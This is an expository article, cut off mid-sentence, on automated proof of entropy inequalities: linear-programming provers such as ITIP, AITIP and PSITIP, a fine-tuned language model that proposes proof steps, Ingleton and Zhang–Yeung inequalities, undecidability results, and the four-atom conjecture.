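A single linear program can find the smallest C for which Shannon-type inequalities prove A(h) ≤ C·B(h), without testing values of C one by one. The program maximises A(h) over the cone subject to B(h) = 1. The maximum is this smallest C, and the dual solution is the proof.

Consider

H(X,Y,Z) ≤ C·[H(X,Y) + H(Y,Z) + H(X,Z)].

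For three independent fair bits, the left side is 3 bits and the bracket is 6 bits, so C must be at least ½. For the other direction,

[H(X,Y) + H(Y,Z) + H(X,Z)] − 2·H(X,Y,Z) = I(X;Z|Y) + I(Y;X,Z).

Both terms on the right are non-negative, so C = ½ always works. The lower bound from the three bits and the upper bound from the identity are both ½, so ½ is the best constant for all distributions. When no distribution attains the program's answer or comes arbitrarily close to it, that answer is only an upper bound on the best constant C*.

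Symmetry makes this example small enough to solve completely. The inequality does not change when X, Y and Z swap roles. If a vector is optimal, so are its rearrangements, and so is their average. We can therefore assume that all single entropies equal some number a, all pair entropies equal b, and the triple entropy is c. The seven unknowns become three, and the nine elemental inequalities become

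c − b ≥ 0, 2a − b ≥ 0, and 2b − a − c ≥ 0.

We maximise c subject to 3b = 1. The last inequality gives c ≤ 2b − a, and the middle one gives a ≥ b/2, so c ≤ 3b/2 = ½. The maximum occurs at a = 1/6, b = 1/3 and c = ½, which is one sixth of the entropy vector of the three bits.

This inequality limits how many answers a database query can return. Suppose three tables, each with N rows, list the allowed pairs (x,y), (y,z) and (x,z), and a query asks for all triples whose three pairs are allowed. If (X,Y,Z) is an answer chosen uniformly at random, then H(X,Y,Z) is the logarithm of the number of answers, and each pair has entropy at most log N. The inequality then implies that there are at most N^(3/2) answers.

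*Query Optimization and Evaluation via Information Theory* (2026), a tutorial on this use of entropy, rewrites such proofs as a sequence of small steps. For the three-variable example, the steps are

H(X,Y) + H(Y,Z) ≥ H(X,Y,Z) + H(Y),

H(Y) + H(X,Z) ≥ H(X,Y,Z).

Each step merges two terms of the right-hand side, until only the two copies of H(X,Y,Z) remain. The tutorial shows that a class of Shannon-type inequalities has proofs of this kind once whole numbers replace the fractions, and turns the steps into an algorithm for answering the query.

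For more complicated queries, people rely on the solver. *Size Bounds for CQs Under Acyclic Constraints* (2026) includes a problem with nine variables, and therefore 511 joint entropies. The solver gives a maximum of 43t/11 for one joint entropy, where t sets the scale of the constraints, and few people would guess the factor 43/11 from numerical examples.

### What each prover added

Yeung and Ying-On Yan wrote the Information Theoretic Inequality Prover (ITIP) in 1996 for MATLAB, a commercial program for numerical computing. The user types an inequality and any conditions, and ITIP reports whether the linear program proves it. A decade later, Xitip replaced the MATLAB solver with a faster one written in C. The IEEE Information Theory Society's *Software* page lists Rethnakaran Pulikkoonattu, Etienne Perron and Suhas Diggavi as Xitip's authors, along with a later web version called oXitip.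 László Csirmaz's minitip (2016) is a small C program with simpler input syntax and a checker for typing errors.

AITIP, by Siu-Wai Ho, Lin Ling, Chee Wei Tan and Yeung, is an online service from 2020. It writes out a proof when an inequality is Shannon-type and otherwise gives hints for building a smallest counterexample. The instructions for convexsoft's *AITIP* use the data processing inequality as their example, and users can run the solver on a graphics processor.

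The next extension handled claims that some variable exists. *An Automated Theorem Proving Framework for Information-Theoretic Results* (Li, 2021) describes PSITIP, a Python program that handles statements of the form "for all X₁, …, Xₙ that satisfy one set of inequalities, there are variables U₁, …, U_l that satisfy another". Conjectures about latent variables have this form. A common way to prove such a statement is to build the new variables from the existing ones, so that an ordinary linear program can check the remaining inequalities.

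Wyner's common information is an example. It is the smallest possible value of I(U;X,Y) among all variables U for which I(X;Y|U) = 0. PSITIP's documentation, Li's *Python Symbolic Information Theoretic Inequality Prover*, includes commands that prove two bounds on it:

- It is at most H(X). Choosing U = X makes I(X;Y|U) zero and I(U;X,Y) equal to H(X).
- It is at least I(X;Y). Here the proof has to cover every allowed U. Since X → U → Y is a Markov chain, data processing gives I(X;Y) ≤ I(X;U), which is at most I(U;X,Y).

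Li tested PSITIP on a standard textbook, *Network Information Theory* by El Gamal and Kim. PSITIP proved 32 of the 56 theorems in the first 14 chapters. Sixteen of the 56 concern Gaussian variables, which it is not designed to handle, so it proved 32 of the 40 within its scope.

PSITIP can also search numerically for a counterexample. Its documentation considers variables for which (X,W) → Y → Z is a Markov chain, and the claim

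c·I(X;W|Y) ≤ H(X|Z).

The sample commands prove the claim for c = ½ and search for a counterexample for c = 3/2, but the largest value that works is c = 1. It works because I(X;W|Y) ≤ H(X|Y) = H(X|Y,Z) ≤ H(X|Z) in such a chain. No larger value works because I(X;W|Y) and H(X|Z) are both 1 bit when X = W is a fair coin and Y and Z are constants.

Yeung and Li's *Machine-Proving of Entropy Inequalities* (2021) is an introduction to ITIP, AITIP and PSITIP. *Quantum Entropy Prover* (Huang, Rippchen and Berta, 2025) develops a counterpart of Yeung's framework for the entropies of quantum states. Quantum entropies need a different list of basic inequalities because the conditional entropy of a quantum system can be negative.

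### Making large programs smaller

Each additional variable more than doubles the number of elemental inequalities, so the toolbox described in *User Manual CAI version-1.0* (Tian, Plank and colleagues, 2020) shrinks the linear program before running the solver. If one variable is a function of others, adding it to them doesn't change their joint entropy, so the toolbox uses a single unknown for the entropy with and without it. If the problem is symmetric, the toolbox also merges entropies that differ only by a renaming of the variables. With strong symmetry, it can handle problems with 16 to 25 variables. Its main purpose is to compute the best bound for an engineering problem, so the user doesn't have to guess an inequality first.

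Chao Tian developed the approach for a problem in distributed storage. Four storage nodes hold a message of size B, and each node has capacity α. Any three nodes must be enough to recover the message. If a node fails, its replacement must be able to restore the lost data by downloading an amount β from each of the other three. Tian's linear program proved that

4α + 6β ≥ 3B.

For example, if each node stores 3/8 of the message size, each download must be at least a quarter of it. The problem has 16 random variables, and Tian showed that 12 of them are enough for the proof. According to Guo and colleagues' 2024 paper, this was the first non-trivial problem in information theory that anyone solved with Yeung's framework. They compare the sizes of the program under different methods:

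| Method | Unknowns | Equations | Inequalities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct linear program | 4,098 | 22,945 | 67,608 |
| ITIP | 600 | 0 | 67,608 |
| Tian's reduction | 176 | 0 | 6,152 |
| Guo and colleagues, 2022 | 101 | 0 | 649 |
| Guo and colleagues, 2024 | none needed | none needed | none needed |

### Proofs without rounding errors

Most solvers use floating-point arithmetic and accept small errors. AITIP's default tolerance is 10⁻⁸, and PSITIP's documentation warns that strict inequalities and added constants are prone to numerical error. In the three-variable example, the claim with C = 0.499999999 is false, because three independent bits give 3 on the left and 2.999999994 on the right, but a solver with a tolerance of 10⁻⁸ could still accept it. Rounding the multipliers to nearby fractions and checking the identity exactly prevents this mistake. The check succeeds for C = ½ but fails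 for the smaller constant whatever fractions are used, because no exact certificate exists.

Another option is to work with exact fractions or symbols throughout. Guo and colleagues' 2022 method does this with computer algebra. One of their examples has the structure of a secret shared among three people. X₁, X₂ and X₃ are the shares and X₄ is the secret. Each share alone reveals nothing, so I(Xᵢ;X₄) = 0, and any two shares determine the secret, so H(X₄|Xᵢ,Xⱼ) = 0. The claim is that each share must have at least as much entropy as the secret. The direct linear program has 15 unknowns, six equations and 28 inequalities, and the method reduces it to two unknowns and six inequalities. The claim also has a short proof by hand:

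H(X₄) = H(X₄|X₂) = I(X₁;X₄|X₂) ≤ H(X₁|X₂) ≤ H(X₁).

The 2024 method often avoids the linear program altogether. It relies on the fact that there are more elemental quantities than joint entropies. With three variables there are nine quantities but only seven entropies, so the nine satisfy two independent linear relations. One of them is the relation behind the data processing inequality,

I(X;Y) + I(X;Z|Y) = I(X;Z) + I(X;Y|Z).

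The program first writes the proposed inequality as a sum of elemental quantities. If a coefficient is negative, the program applies Gaussian elimination, using one of the relations to replace that quantity with others. For example, I(X;Z) has a negative coefficient in I(X;Y) + I(X;Z|Y) − I(X;Z), and substituting for it turns the whole expression into I(X;Y|Z). Once no negative coefficients remain, the expression is a proof of the inequality.

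Depending on the order of the substitutions, the program can get stuck even when a proof exists. On Tian's problem, 10 of 100 runs succeeded. Getting a success took 12 attempts and 80 seconds. The resulting proof uses only 28 of the 10,189 inequalities that remained after substituting the conditions. On another problem, with eight variables and 14 conditions, 32 of 100 runs succeeded. When the program gets stuck, it can still pass a smaller linear program to a solver. Guo and colleagues conjecture that some order always works when a proof exists, but they don't prove it.

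### A language model that proposes the steps

Wong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Proving of Shannon-Type Entropy Inequalities via Fine-Tuned Language Models*, replaced the linear program with a language model, a version of Qwen3 with only 0.6 billion parameters, that works one step at a time. The model takes the proposed expression as input and outputs a single non-negative term, such as 3·I(A;B|C) or a multiple of a given condition. A separate program subtracts the term and passes the remainder back to the model. If the remainder reaches exactly zero, the subtracted terms add up to the original expression and form a certificate. Bad output from the model cannot lead to a false proof, because the separate program does all the arithmetic.

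A single bad step can ruin an attempt, so Wong and colleagues added a beam search, which keeps many partial proofs at once. In the final version, the search keeps the 32 best remainders, takes six suggestions from the model for each, and continues for up to 24 steps. It ranks remainders by the total size of their negative coefficients, smallest first. This ranking is as important as the model. When they replaced it with random scores, the number of proofs on a set of 30 problems fell from 25 to 7. One published proof reduces a 22-term expression in 14 variables to zero in seven steps, the first of which subtracts 6·H(X₆,X₈,X₉|X₂,X₄,X₅,X₇,X₁₃,X₁₄).

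They made each training example backwards, by adding up random non-negative terms to get an inequality and recording those terms as the steps of its proof. The training problems had three to nine variables. The final test had 60 problems with 10 to 15 variables, ten of each size. The model with beam search proved 51 of them, or 85%. PSITIP proved 20, or 33.3%, with a limit of 300 seconds per problem.

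AITIP accepts only equations as conditions, so Wong and colleagues compared it with PSITIP on a separate set of problems. The table shows the number of proofs out of ten.

| Variables | Fine-tuned model, main test | PSITIP, main test | AITIP, equations only | PSITIP, equations only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 11 | 9 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 12 | 7 | 0 | 10 | 4 |
| 13 | 8 | 0 | 8 | 1 |
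| 14 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 15 | 8 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

According to the paper's text, PSITIP solved every problem with up to 12 variables, but these figures show that it solved none of the 12-variable problems in the main test. AITIP proved 38 of 40 problems with up to 13 variables, so the linear program itself can handle problems well past the size at which PSITIP runs out of time. The paper gives no results for the language model on AITIP's problems, so it doesn't show which of the two is better at 12 or 13 variables. At 15 variables AITIP used 36.5 gigabytes of memory, while the language model needs as little as 2.33 gigabytes of graphics card memory.

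Wong and colleagues also measured the 85% only on problems that came from the same kind of generator as the training data and were constructed to have a proof. The figure therefore doesn't show how useful the method is for a conjecture that may be false. If the search fails, the inequality may still be Shannon-type, whereas a linear program that finishes determines whether it is.

The larger problems may also be easier than their size suggests. To save computing time, Wong and colleagues made the problems with 11 to 15 variables by randomly relabelling problems with ten. Renaming alone would leave only ten variables in use, but their printed 14-variable example uses all 14, so they must have done more than rename. A standard linear program grows with the number of variables even if the shortest proof does not, which may be why PSITIP's results drop sharply at 12 variables while the model's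 show no clear trend from 11 to 15.

It is also unclear whether a larger model would do better. Wong and colleagues report that a version with 1.7 billion parameters proved 14 of 30 especially hard problems, compared with nine for the smaller model, and they say that both used the same search settings. However, their table of search settings shows that the smaller model proved nine with a narrower search and 16 with the settings they describe.

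They also gave the 60 test problems to two general-purpose models through their websites, without the beam search. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 proved one and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 proved none. They then tried two other models inside the beam search on five small problems. DeepSeek V3.2 proved one and GPT-5.4-mini proved none, and many of their suggestions were not in the required format. Newer models have since superseded all four, so these scores don't indicate what general-purpose models can do now.

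Researchers have already used general-purpose AI models to help prove harder inequalities than these. *From Formulation to Articulation* (2026), a survey of AI-assisted research in information theory, describes several proofs of the Courtade–Kumar conjecture in which models helped. The conjecture is that, given a string of independent fair bits and a noisy copy of it, no yes-or-no function of the original string shares more information with the copy than a single bit of the original does. One team formulated the approach and used ChatGPT to develop the proofs. Another worked mainly with Google's Gemini and also used Anthropic and OpenAI models. Yeung's linear program could not have settled this conjecture, because it relies on the elemental inequalities, which hold for every distribution, and the conjectured bound depends on the exact distribution of the bits and the noise.

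## Inequalities that the linear program cannot decide

When the linear program fails to prove an inequality, the inequality is either false or true but not Shannon-type. The inequality is false if the violating vector the solver finds is the entropy vector of a distribution, or a limit of such vectors.

With up to three variables, any inequality that the program cannot prove is false. Weilenmann and Colbeck (2017), in *Analysing causal structures with entropy*, explain that every vector in the three-variable cone is a limit of entropy vectors. This is no longer the case with four variables, and the program can fail to prove a true inequality. For example, it cannot prove either of two similar-looking inequalities, although only one of them is false.

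### Ingleton's inequality

The false one is Ingleton's inequality, the target of several of the numerical searches. We can write it as Ing ≥ 0, where

Ing = I(A;B|C) + I(A;B|D) + I(C;D) − I(A;B).

It comes from linear algebra. Aubrey Ingleton showed in 1971 that the dimensions of any four subspaces of a vector space satisfy it.

The linear program can return a vector with H(C,D) = 4, an entropy of 3 for each of the other five pairs, 2 for each single variable, and 4 for each triple and for all four variables together. This vector satisfies all 28 elemental inequalities. The first three terms of Ing are zero and I(A;B) = 2 + 2 − 3 = 1, so Ing = −1. However, the vector is twice one of the six unattainable corners that Walsh and Weber found. *Structural Properties of Entropic Vectors and Stability of the Ingleton Inequality* (Matveev and Romashchenko, 2025) points out that it is not even a limit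 of entropy vectors. It therefore doesn't refute the inequality.

The four-outcome example from Liu and Walsh's search does refute it. In its simplest form, C and D are independent fair bits, A = C and D, and B = C or D. If C = 0 then A must be 0, and if C = 1 then B must be 1. Either way one of A and B is constant, so I(A;B|C) = 0. The same argument gives I(A;B|D) = 0, and I(C;D) = 0 because the bits are independent. But A and B are not independent, since A = 1 forces B = 1:

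I(A;B) = 0.811 + 0.811 − 1.5 = 0.123 bits.

So Ing is about −0.123 bits. Dividing this by the joint entropy of 2 bits gives −0.061, the distribution's score in the search.

Ingleton's inequality is still useful for testing other conjectures about four variables. It has six versions, one for each choice of the pair that plays the role of A and B. Every vector that satisfies the elemental inequalities and all six versions is a limit of entropy vectors. If the linear program fails to prove a conjecture, a researcher can therefore add the six versions as constraints and run it again. If the minimum is still minus infinity, the conjecture is false. If it rises to zero, the conjecture can fail only at distributions that violate Ingleton's inequality, and the researcher needs another method to decide it.

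### The Zhang–Yeung inequality and the copy step

In 1998, Zhen Zhang and Raymond Yeung found the first unconditional inequality that is true but not Shannon-type:

I(A;B) ≤ 2·I(A;B|C) + I(A;B|D) + I(C;D) + I(A;C|B) + I(B;C|A).

It is a weaker form of Ingleton's inequality, because we can also write it as

Ing + I(A;B|C) + I(A;C|B) + I(B;C|A) ≥ 0.

At the vector above, the three added terms are zero and the sum is −1, so the linear program cannot prove this inequality either. In the example with "and" and "or", the added terms are 0, 0.189 and 0.189 bits, which more than make up for the −0.123.

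The proof needs a fifth variable, a copy C′ of C, which we add in what is called the copy step. For any A, B, C and D, we sample all four, then draw C′ from the conditional distribution of C given A and B, ignoring the sampled values of C and D. The triple (A,B,C′) has the same distribution as (A,B,C), and C′ is independent of (C,D) given A and B.

In the "and" and "or" example, C′ = C whenever A = B, because A and B then determine C. When A = 0 and B = 1, exactly one of C and D is 1, and C′ is a new fair coin toss.

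The proof starts from an identity that holds for any three variables:

I(A;B) = I(C′;A,B) + I(A;B|C′) − I(A;C′|B) − I(B;C′|A).

To bound the term I(C′;A,B), we use the independence of the copy, which gives

I(C′;A,B) ≤ I(C′;A,B|C) + I(C′;A,B|D) + I(C;D).

When the copy is independent in this way, I(C′;A,B|C) = I(C′;A,B) − I(C′;C), and the same holds with D in place of C. The claim then becomes I(C′;C) + I(C′;D) ≤ I(C′;A,B) + I(C;D). The left side is at most I(C′;C,D) + I(C;D), and I(C′;C,D) ≤ I(C′;A,B) by data processing.

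The same independence also gives

I(C′;A,B|C) ≤ I(A;B|C) + I(A;C′|B) + I(B;C′|A),

and the corresponding bound with D as the condition. Putting everything together,

I(A;B) ≤ I(A;B|C) + I(A;B|D) + I(C;D) + I(A;B|C′) + I(A;C′|B) + I(B;C′|A).

The last three terms involve only A, B and C′, so replacing C′ with C doesn't change them. The result is the Zhang–Yeung inequality.

Nothing in the argument requires the copied variable to be C. Copying any fifth variable W gives

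Ing + I(A;B|W) + I(A;W|B) + I(B;W|A) ≥ 0.

If some W is a function of A and also of B, and contains everything they share, then the last three terms are zero and Ingleton's inequality holds. In *Spectral Conditions for the Ingleton Inequality*, Matveev and Romashchenko (2026) show that violations can stay small even when no W comes close to doing this. One of their examples is a random point A and a random line B through it, in a projective plane over a field with q elements. A and B share about log q bits, and they conjecture that no W can extract much of this information. Yet for every choice of C and D, the violation is at most a constant times the logarithm of H(A,B,C,D), so such pairs are a poor place to look for large violations.

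### Putting copies into the linear program

A researcher doesn't have to find such a proof by hand. The properties of a copy are linear equations between joint entropies, so they can go into the linear program as constraints. For the Zhang–Yeung inequality, the program has five variables, and therefore 31 joint entropies and 85 elemental inequalities. The copy step adds the equations

H(C′) = H(C), H(A,C′) = H(A,C), H(B,C′) = H(B,C), H(A,B,C′) = H(A,B,C), and I(C′;C,D|A,B) = 0.

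The program then minimises the same expression in A, B, C and D, but now the minimum is zero. The dual solution is again a certificate, and it proves the inequality for every distribution of four variables because each one has a copy that satisfies the equations.

Researchers at first used this method to collect new inequalities, which they then added to the linear programs for their problems. *How to Use Undiscovered Information Inequalities* (2019) skips the first stage and puts the copies directly into the program for each problem. One problem is to find how large the shares must be in a certain scheme that splits a secret among seven people. Two copy steps add four variables to the original eight, and the program uses only Shannon-type inequalities for the twelve. A solver using exact fractions then produces a certificate free of rounding errors, but it is far too long for a person to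 read. *Bounds on Guessing Numbers and Secret Sharing Combining Information Theory Methods* (Gürpinar, 2023) uses the same approach to improve bounds for other secret-sharing schemes and for a game in which players guess the colours of their own hats.

According to the 2019 paper, copy steps are enough for all known proofs of unconditional non-Shannon-type inequalities. Choosing the steps is difficult because the researcher has to decide which variables to copy and which to hold fixed, and can also copy the copies. Each copy also makes the program larger. If the program still finds no proof, the inequality may be false, or its proof may need different copies.

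### Why no finite list is enough

It would be simpler to find all the missing inequalities once and add them to the program permanently. František Matúš proved in 2007 that this is impossible with four or more variables, because no finite list of linear inequalities describes all the limits of entropy vectors. One of his infinite families is

Ing + (1/k)·I(A;B|C) + ((k+1)/2)·[I(A;C|B) + I(B;C|A)] ≥ 0 for k = 1, 2, 3, …

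The case k = 1 is the Zhang–Yeung inequality. The other cases reduce the weight of I(A;B|C) but increase the weight of the bracket, so the most useful k depends on the distribution. Suppose that I(A;B|C) is 1 bit and the bracket is 0.02 bits:

| k | Lower bound on Ing (bits) |
|---|---|
| 1 | −1.02 |
| 10 | −0.21 |
| 100 | −1.02 |

As the bracket shrinks, the best k grows without limit.

### Conditions that hold only approximately

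When the bracket is exactly zero, we can let k go to infinity in this family, which leaves Ing ≥ 0. So Ingleton's inequality is true for every distribution with I(A;C|B) = I(B;C|A) = 0.

Boege (2022), in *No Eleventh Conditional Ingleton Inequality*, completed the list of conditions of this kind. Apart from swapping A with B or C with D, there are ten minimal sets of conditional independences that make Ingleton's inequality true. Five of them consist of a single condition:

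I(A;B) = 0, I(A;C) = 0, I(A;C|D) = 0, I(C;D|A,B) = 0, or I(A;C|B,D) = 0.

These are harmless when they hold only approximately. In each case, Ing plus the quantity in the condition is a sum of non-negative terms, so if I(A;C) is 0.01 bits, for example, Ing is at least −0.01 bits. The other five sets have two conditions each:

- I(C;D) = I(C;D|A) = 0
- I(C;D|A) = I(B;D|A) = 0
- I(A;C|B) = I(B;C|A) = 0
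- I(A;B|C) = I(A;C|B) = 0
- I(A;C|B) = I(A;D|B) = 0

For these, no finite multiples of the two quantities are enough to make up for the possible violation.

To show that the list was complete, Boege needed a distribution that violates Ingleton's inequality and satisfies four conditions exactly: I(C;D) = 0, I(A;C|B) = 0, I(B;D|A) = 0 and I(A;B|C,D) = 0. An ordinary numerical search gives decimals that satisfy these conditions only approximately. Boege instead took four binary variables, set six of the 16 probabilities to zero, and solved the conditions algebraically, which left two free parameters. Choosing fractions for them gave an exact counterexample with Ing of about −0.00757 nats, or −0.011 bits.

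Of the conditions in the list, I(C;D) = I(C;D|A) = 0, from Zhang and Yeung's 1997 inequality, is the most misleading when it holds only approximately. In the example with a line L, a parabola R and their common points X and Y, the inequality is I(L;R) ≤ I(L;R|X) + I(L;R|Y). For q = 1009, I(X;Y|L) is exactly zero and I(X;Y) is only 0.0099 bits, but the inequality fails by 0.999 bits.

*Do essentially conditional information inequalities have a physical meaning?* removes this small dependence between the points by passing to a limit. The construction takes N independent repetitions of the example and replaces the N values of X with a compressed description that keeps only the information missing from the N values of Y. This description is almost independent of the N values of Y, and the other entropies change little. Dividing the entropies by N and letting N grow gives a limit of entropy vectors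 at which both conditions hold exactly and, if q is large enough, the inequality fails. An unconditional inequality that holds for every distribution also holds at every such limit, and so does anything the linear program proves with copy steps. The program therefore cannot prove the 1997 inequality, however many copies the researcher adds.

Other conditional inequalities weaken gradually as their conditions are relaxed. Matveev and Romashchenko (2025) prove that if I(A;C|B) and I(B;C|A) are each at most ε·I(A;B), then Ing is at least −c·√ε·I(A;B) for some constant c. *Revisiting the Stability of the Ingleton Inequality* (Csirmaz, 2026) gives a simpler proof with explicit constants. If the two conditional mutual informations sum to at most I(A;B)/k² for a whole number k > 1, then Ing ≥ −(3/k)·I(A;B).

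The square root comes from a trade-off in Matúš's family. The first added term contributes an error of about 1/k and the bracket contributes about kε, so the total is smallest when k is close to 1/√ε. Matveev and Romashchenko obtain the same trade-off without the family, by copying C repeatedly to build a variable W that captures more and more of what A and B share. Each copy can add about ε to the error, and about 1/√ε copies may be needed.

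The error is much smaller if D satisfies the same conditions as C, so that I(A;D|B) and I(B;D|A) are also at most ε·I(A;B). By symmetry, the argument can then proceed in rounds that each roughly halve the shared information still missing from W. About log(1/ε) rounds are enough, and the total error is of order ε·log(1/ε). In Csirmaz's version, if I(A;D|B) + I(B;D|A) is at most I(A;B)/2^k, and the same holds with C in place of D, then Ing ≥ −(3k/2^k)·I(A;B). With a limit of I(A;B)/1024, the violation is at most 2.9% of I(A;B), compared with 9.4% when only C satisfies the limit.

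It is only partly known whether these error terms are the best possible:

- When I(A;C|B) and I(B;C|A) are small, known examples rule out any error of smaller order than ε^(2/3). The true order is somewhere between that and √ε.
- When I(A;B|C) and I(B;C|A) are small compared with I(A;C), the error is again of order √ε, and examples show that this cannot be improved.
- When all four quantities are small, nobody knows whether ε·log(1/ε) is the best order. If it is, then even finitely many polynomial inequalities cannot describe the set of entropy vectors for four variables.

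The first of these facts also shows why four variables need infinitely many linear inequalities. If a finite list were enough, linear programming duality would provide finite multipliers for the conditions, and the error would be at most a constant times ε. The error in the examples exceeds any such bound when ε is small enough.

When a program tests a conditional inequality numerically and accepts conditions within 10⁻⁶ of zero as satisfied, it can report violations hundreds of times larger than that tolerance, even if the inequality is true. A smaller tolerance reduces these false violations in the gradual cases, but not for the 1997 inequality.

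Csirmaz also studies six variables, with a second pair E and F in place of C and D. Write Ing′ for the Ingleton expression with this second pair. For every whole number k ≥ 1,

Ing + Ing′ + I(A;D|B) + I(B;D|A) + (k−1)·[I(A;C|B) + I(B;C|A)] + (1/k)·I(A;B) ≥ 0.

If C and D nearly satisfy the conditions above, then Ing + Ing′ can be only slightly negative, even though those conditions don't involve E or F. A large violation for E and F therefore requires a large positive Ing for C and D. The inequality gives an error of order √ε. Csirmaz proposes another family of inequalities that would reduce the error to order ε·log(1/ε), and has checked it numerically for k from 0 to 9. Obtaining the smaller error requires the inequalities for arbitrarily large k, so they still have to be proved for general k.

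### What an algorithm can decide

A computer can eventually refute any false unconditional inequality. It goes through all distributions with rational probabilities and computes b·h for each, returning to earlier ones with more digits each time so that it doesn't get stuck trying to determine the sign of a value that is exactly zero. If the inequality is false, some distribution makes b·h negative, and because entropy changes continuously with the probabilities, so does a nearby distribution with rational probabilities. *Decision Problems in Information Theory* (Abo Khamis, Kolaitis and colleagues, 2020) proves a more general version.

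If the inequality is true, this search never ends. Deciding every case also requires a method that eventually confirms every true inequality. Copy steps would provide one if they could prove every true inequality, but nobody has shown that they can. Abo Khamis and colleagues list as an open problem whether any algorithm can decide all unconditional linear inequalities, and the later results on conditional inequalities do not settle it.

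No algorithm can correctly decide every conditional inequality. Li (2022) shows in *Undecidability of Network Coding, Conditional Information Inequalities, and Conditional Independence Implication* that no algorithm can even determine, for every list of conditional independences, whether they force another one to hold.

The proof builds on the pattern of two coins and their xor. If three variables are pairwise independent and each is a function of the other two, all three are uniform over the same number of values. Li imposes several such patterns on seven variables, which forces their values to add like the elements of an Abelian group. Further variables encode equations in a finite monoid, which is a finite set with an associative multiplication and an identity element. Whether some equations imply another in every finite monoid is known to be undecidable, so the question about independence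 is undecidable too.

No algorithm can therefore always tell whether one linear inequality between entropies implies another. A list of independences can be written as a single inequality, in which the sum of the corresponding conditional mutual informations is at most zero. Since none of them can be negative, each must then be zero.

Kühne and Yashfe (2022), in *On Entropic and Almost Multilinear Representability of Matroids*, proved the result on conditional independence separately, using matroids. A matroid assigns a whole-number rank to every subset of a finite set, following rules that the dimensions of spans also obey. No algorithm can decide whether the ranks of a given matroid are proportional to the joint entropies of some random variables. An algorithm for conditional independence could be used to decide this, so no such algorithm can exist.

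Here, too, a computer can eventually refute every false implication. Once the number of values of each variable is fixed, the conditions are polynomial equations in finitely many probabilities, which an algorithm can solve exactly. The program increases the number of values until it finds a counterexample. No proof method that a computer can carry out can confirm every true implication, because running it alongside this search would decide whether any given implication holds, which no algorithm can do. For the same reason, no computable formula can bound in advance the number of values a counterexample may need.

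The problem is decidable if every variable is limited to a known number of values. *The Undecidability of Conditional Affine Information Inequalities and Conditional Independence Implication* (2021) shows that limiting only one variable to at most two values leaves the problem undecidable.

*On the Recognition Problem for Limits of Entropy Functions* (Yashfe, 2025) extends these results to limits, showing that no algorithm can decide whether a given vector of whole numbers is a limit of entropy vectors. A researcher faces the same question when a proof fails and the linear program returns a vector that may or may not come from distributions. It follows that no algorithm can always tell whether a conclusion must nearly hold when its conditions nearly hold.

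Yashfe's theorem leaves the question open for unconditional inequalities, because a researcher can prove or refute an inequality without determining whether one particular vector is a limit of entropy vectors. For example, the vector that the program returns for Ingleton's inequality is not such a limit, but two fair bits together with their "and" and "or" still violate the inequality.

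## The largest violation of Ingleton's inequality

Two fair bits with their "and" and "or" break Ingleton's inequality by 0.123 bits. A thousand independent repetitions of the example break it by about 123 bits, so the size of a violation means little until we divide it by the joint entropy, which grows at the same rate. The largest normalised violation is

M = sup { −Ing/H(A,B,C,D) : H(A,B,C,D) > 0 }.

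M is the smallest constant c for which the inequality −Ing ≤ c·H(A,B,C,D) always holds. It is also the negative of the lowest possible Ingleton score. From here on we reverse the sign of every score, so a higher score means a stronger violation.

The score matters in network coding, where the nodes of a network combine messages instead of only forwarding them. Linear codes always satisfy Ingleton's inequality. According to *Violations of the Ingleton Inequality and Revising the Four-Atom Conjecture* (Boston and Nan, 2020), the score therefore indicates how much capacity a network can lose by using only linear codes.

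### The four-atom conjecture

The "and" and "or" example shows that M is at least 0.061. Its four outcomes are equally likely, but some other weights give a higher score. For example, C and D can both be 0 with probability 0.35, both be 1 with probability 0.35, and take each of the two unequal pairs of values with probability 0.15. I(A;B|C) and I(A;B|D) are still zero, so −Ing = I(A;B) − I(C;D).

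C and D are each fair bits, and A and B are functions of them, so

H(A,B,C,D) = H(C,D) = 0.70·log₂(1/0.35) + 0.30·log₂(1/0.15) = 1.88129,

I(C;D) = 2 − 1.88129 = 0.11871.

A is 1 with probability 0.35 and B is 1 with probability 0.65, so each has 0.93407 bits of entropy. The pair (A,B) is (0,0), (0,1) or (1,1) with probabilities 0.35, 0.30 and 0.35, which gives 1.58129 bits. Therefore

I(A;B) = 0.93407 + 0.93407 − 1.58129 = 0.28685,

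−Ing/H(A,B,C,D) = (0.28685 − 0.11871)/1.88129 = 0.08937.

Making C and D agree more often adds 0.119 bits to the right side of Ingleton's inequality, but it raises the left side from 0.123 to 0.287 bits. If p is the probability of each equal pair and h(p) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability p, the score is

[2h(p) − 1 − 2p] / [1 + h(2p)].

*Entropy Region and Convolution* (Matúš and Csirmaz, 2013) shows that this score has a single maximum, 0.089373, at p ≈ 0.350457. The score is 0.082 at both p = 0.3 and p = 0.4.

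No other weights on these four outcomes are known to do better, and for a while no other distribution was known to. In *Non-Shannon Information Inequalities in Four Random Variables*, Dougherty, Freiling and Zeger (2011) ran hill-climbs with Newton's method from random starting distributions in which each variable took 2 to 10 values. The most successful climbs all led to the four-outcome distribution, a relabelled version of it, or several independent copies of it. The three researchers conjectured that no distribution beats its score, so that M ≈ 0.089373. This is the four-atom conjecture, where an atom is an outcome with positive probability.

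### How a lower score refuted the conjecture

Matúš and Csirmaz refuted the conjecture with a distribution whose own score is only 0.0783. It has 40 outcomes, and each variable takes four values. The refutation works because they found a way to remove the part of the joint entropy in the denominator that contributes nothing to the violation.

Part of this entropy is private to a single variable. For example, H(A|B,C,D) is the information in A that the other three variables do not determine. Ing consists of mutual informations, so private information does not affect it. To remove the private information, we take N independent copies of the four variables. For each variable, we compress its N values into a description that records only what the other three leave undetermined, and we then condition on these descriptions. As N grows, the resulting entropies divided by N approach a vector with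 the same Ing and no private information.

A similar step removes I(A;B|C,D), the information that A and B share once C and D are known. It conditions on a compressed description of A of that size, and again Ing stays the same. For the 40-outcome distribution, the published probabilities give these figures:

| | −Ing (bits) | Joint entropy (bits) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original distribution | 0.3135 | 4.005 | 0.0783 |
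| Without private information | 0.3135 | 3.435 | 0.0913 |
| Also without I(A;B\|C,D) | 0.3135 | 3.392 | 0.0924 |

The final score, 0.09243 to five decimals, belongs to a limit of entropy vectors, not to the 40-outcome distribution itself. Because M is a supremum, this is enough to show that M is at least 0.09243 to five decimals. There are distributions with scores arbitrarily close to the limit's, so some of them beat 0.089373, although the argument does not give explicit probabilities for any of them.

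Both steps together amount to a change of denominator. The transformed score is

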